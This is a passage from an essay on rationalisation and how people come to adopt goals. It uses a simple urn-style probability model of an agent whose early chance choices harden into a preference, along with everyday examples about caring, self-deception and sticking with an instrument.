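Cushman accepts that rationalisation helps people cooperate, and adds that it lets them pass on what they know in a more useful form. "I eat these cookies because I love the peanuts in them" is much more helpful to a friend with a peanut allergy than "Eat these cookies!" But he doubts that people seek consistency for its own sake. A company with headquarters in New York and Los Angeles could become more consistent by moving both to Topeka, but it would do better to move the weaker office to the stronger one's city. Similarly, he argues,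 someone whose habits conflict with her plans should keep whichever is more reliable and adjust the other. His argument gives a good reason to want minds that work this way, but it isn't evidence that human minds do.

### A preference that begins in chance

A toy model shows how a stable preference could develop from nothing. It is only an illustration, and much simpler than anything tsvibt or Cushman describes. An agent repeatedly chooses between A and B. It starts with one mark for each, and after every choice it adds a mark for the option it chose. Its choices follow the rule

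P(choose A) = marks for A / total marks

The first choice is therefore a coin toss. If the agent chooses A, it will choose A again with probability 2/3, and if it does, it will choose A a third time with probability 3/4.

After n choices, the probability of any particular sequence with k choices of A is

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

whatever order the choices came in. There are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) possible orders, so the probability of choosing A exactly k times is 1/(n + 1). After ten choices, for example, every total from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11. In the long run, A's share of the choices settles at a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One agent in five ends up choosing the same option at least 90% of the time.

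Early accidents have lasting effects. An agent that chooses A first has a 75% chance of choosing A more often than B in the long run. If it chooses A the first three times, the chance is about 94%.

This agent only preserves the proportions it happens to have reached, whereas tsvibt's hypothesis is that people pursue a goal more coherently after adopting it. To represent this, suppose the agent chooses in proportion to the square of each option's number of marks. After choosing A once, it chooses A again with probability 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17. About 54% of these agents repeat their first choice forever, so their records are perfectly consistent even though they began with a 50/50 random choice.

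Now compare the original agent with one that had a preference from the start. Someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1 and builds an agent that always chooses A with probability p, whatever it did before. The probability of a particular sequence with k choices of A, averaged over the possible values of p, is

∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The same is true of the agent that counts marks. No record of free choices, however long or consistent, can help an observer tell which of the two agents he is watching.

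He could find out by removing B for the first ten choices, so that the agent has to choose A. The agent that counts marks then has eleven for A and one for B, so when B comes back it chooses A with probability 11/12. The agent with a built-in preference still chooses A with whatever probability it had before, which averages 1/2.

Neither agent has a goal in the causal sense, because both would keep choosing A even if A stopped benefiting them. An imputed goal becomes a real one when the person starts to adjust their actions to achieve it. If the joinery course closes and the man looks for another, learning joinery has become one of his goals, however he acquired it.

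### Fictitious, tacit and badly pursued goals

tsvibt asks how a fictitious goal differs from one that is real but tacit, or that the person pursues badly. Suppose a woman drives an elderly neighbour to the shops every Friday. After a year she concludes that she has been doing it because she cares about him. She might be right or wrong, and the difference lies in what she would have done during that year if helping him had become less convenient.

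| Her goal of helping him, before she named it | If she had stopped passing the shops on her way to work |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: she took him because it was on her way | She would have stopped taking him |
| Tacit: she cared but had never thought about it | She would have gone out of her way to take him |
| Badly pursued: she cared but was disorganised | She would have tried to take him, but often forgotten or arrived late |

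The line between these cases isn't always sharp. She might have been willing to drive five minutes out of her way but not twenty. Then she already cared a little, and deciding that she cares about him strengthened a weak goal. Many real cases may be like this. tsvibt notes that someone who finds herself paying attention to a subject, and decides that it must matter to her, could be inventing a goal or cooperating with some part of herself that already wanted something. He is unsure whether the difference between an implicit goal and mere behaviour can always be tested, or whether the two are sometimes different descriptions of the same thing.

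A similar uncertainty affects Cushman's claim that the reasons people construct are fictions. If the infant at the edge already has some rudimentary state that works like a belief in danger, then she has clarified a reason she already had. If people never really have beliefs and desires, the reasons they adopt remain fictional even when they later act on them. Cushman rejects the second possibility, citing experiments which suggest that people predict the consequences of their options and choose according to how much they value those consequences. A person adjusting a thermostat often chooses this way, though the thermostat itself doesn't. His reply doesn't settle what the infant had in her mind before she explained herself.

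The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that if people often rationalise and then act on the results, many of their later actions will have the causes they name. The woman may be wrong about why she drove her neighbour last year but right about why she drives him now. Roskies concludes that most such explanations wouldn't be fictions. Her argument depends on how often people act on the reasons they adopt, and the experiments on choice suggest that the effect is often small. Still, saying "I do it because I care about him" can make it true later, even if it was false when first said.

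### When to adopt an imputed goal

A person who can invent reasons for what she does can also deceive herself. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz describes a scientist who ignores her colleagues' warnings that her research is unsound, and tells herself that they can't understand such original ideas. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe Dana, whose newsagent gives her $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself he is a fool who once sold her a damp newspaper, and she keeps the money. Dana finds her excuse before she acts, and she would think it wrong if someone else kept the change.

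Cushman replies that rationalisation can be harmful in one use and still be useful in another. He distinguishes self-serving rationalisation, which protects a person's image, from the kind that improves her reasoning, and he thinks most experiments underestimate the useful kind. In the experiment on holiday destinations, for instance, people had little to learn from explaining their choice, because the choice they thought they had made was random. Someone in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece without knowing why may learn more by asking herself what attracts her.

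That is a fair point about the experiments, but it leaves the theory with little direct support. Saxe and Nettle ask for evidence that people who rationalise more make better plans. The closest evidence Cushman offers is that people who quickly give the right answer to a tricky sum often can't explain it until they have thought for a while. But they can check their explanation by doing the arithmetic, and the woman has no similar way to check whether she cared about her neighbour last year.

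She doesn't need to know that to decide whether to care about her neighbour from now on. A good test is whether she would still want the goal if she learned that her past behaviour had been an accident. If she likes him and he needs the help, she has good reasons to keep driving him whatever her motives were last year. The man has a good reason to take up joinery if ten years of repairs have made him skilful and he enjoys the work. "I must have wanted this all along" is a much weaker reason, because he may be wrong.

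The record can still be informative. If someone keeps being drawn to an activity without knowing why, she may have noticed something about it that she can't yet put into words. How seriously she should take the tendency depends on where it came from. An instinct to avoid high edges is still useful, but a taste for sugar that helped people when food was scarce may not be a good guide when food is plentiful. Cushman, who measures success by biological fitness, accepts that what was fit for the past may not suit the present, and that what is fit may not be ethical.

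It can even be reasonable to adopt a goal that past behaviour gives no evidence for. Suppose a student likes the violin and the cello equally and started the violin only because the school had one to spare. If she switches every few months, she will never play either well. Deciding that she is a violinist lets her build on what she has learned, and she loses nothing as long as the cello wouldn't have suited her better. tsvibt similarly suggests that sticking to past investments is often useful because it stops people from abandoning what they start.

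If she is still playing thirty years later, her friends may say that she was born to be a violinist. Her persistence could be weak evidence for this, because people may be more likely to give up a goal that doesn't suit them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of students who already had a special liking for the violin would keep playing, compared with 60% of those who merely decided to be violinists. Thirty years of playing would then multiply the odds of an early liking by only 1.5. If both groups were equally likely to keep playing, her persistence wouldn't change the odds.
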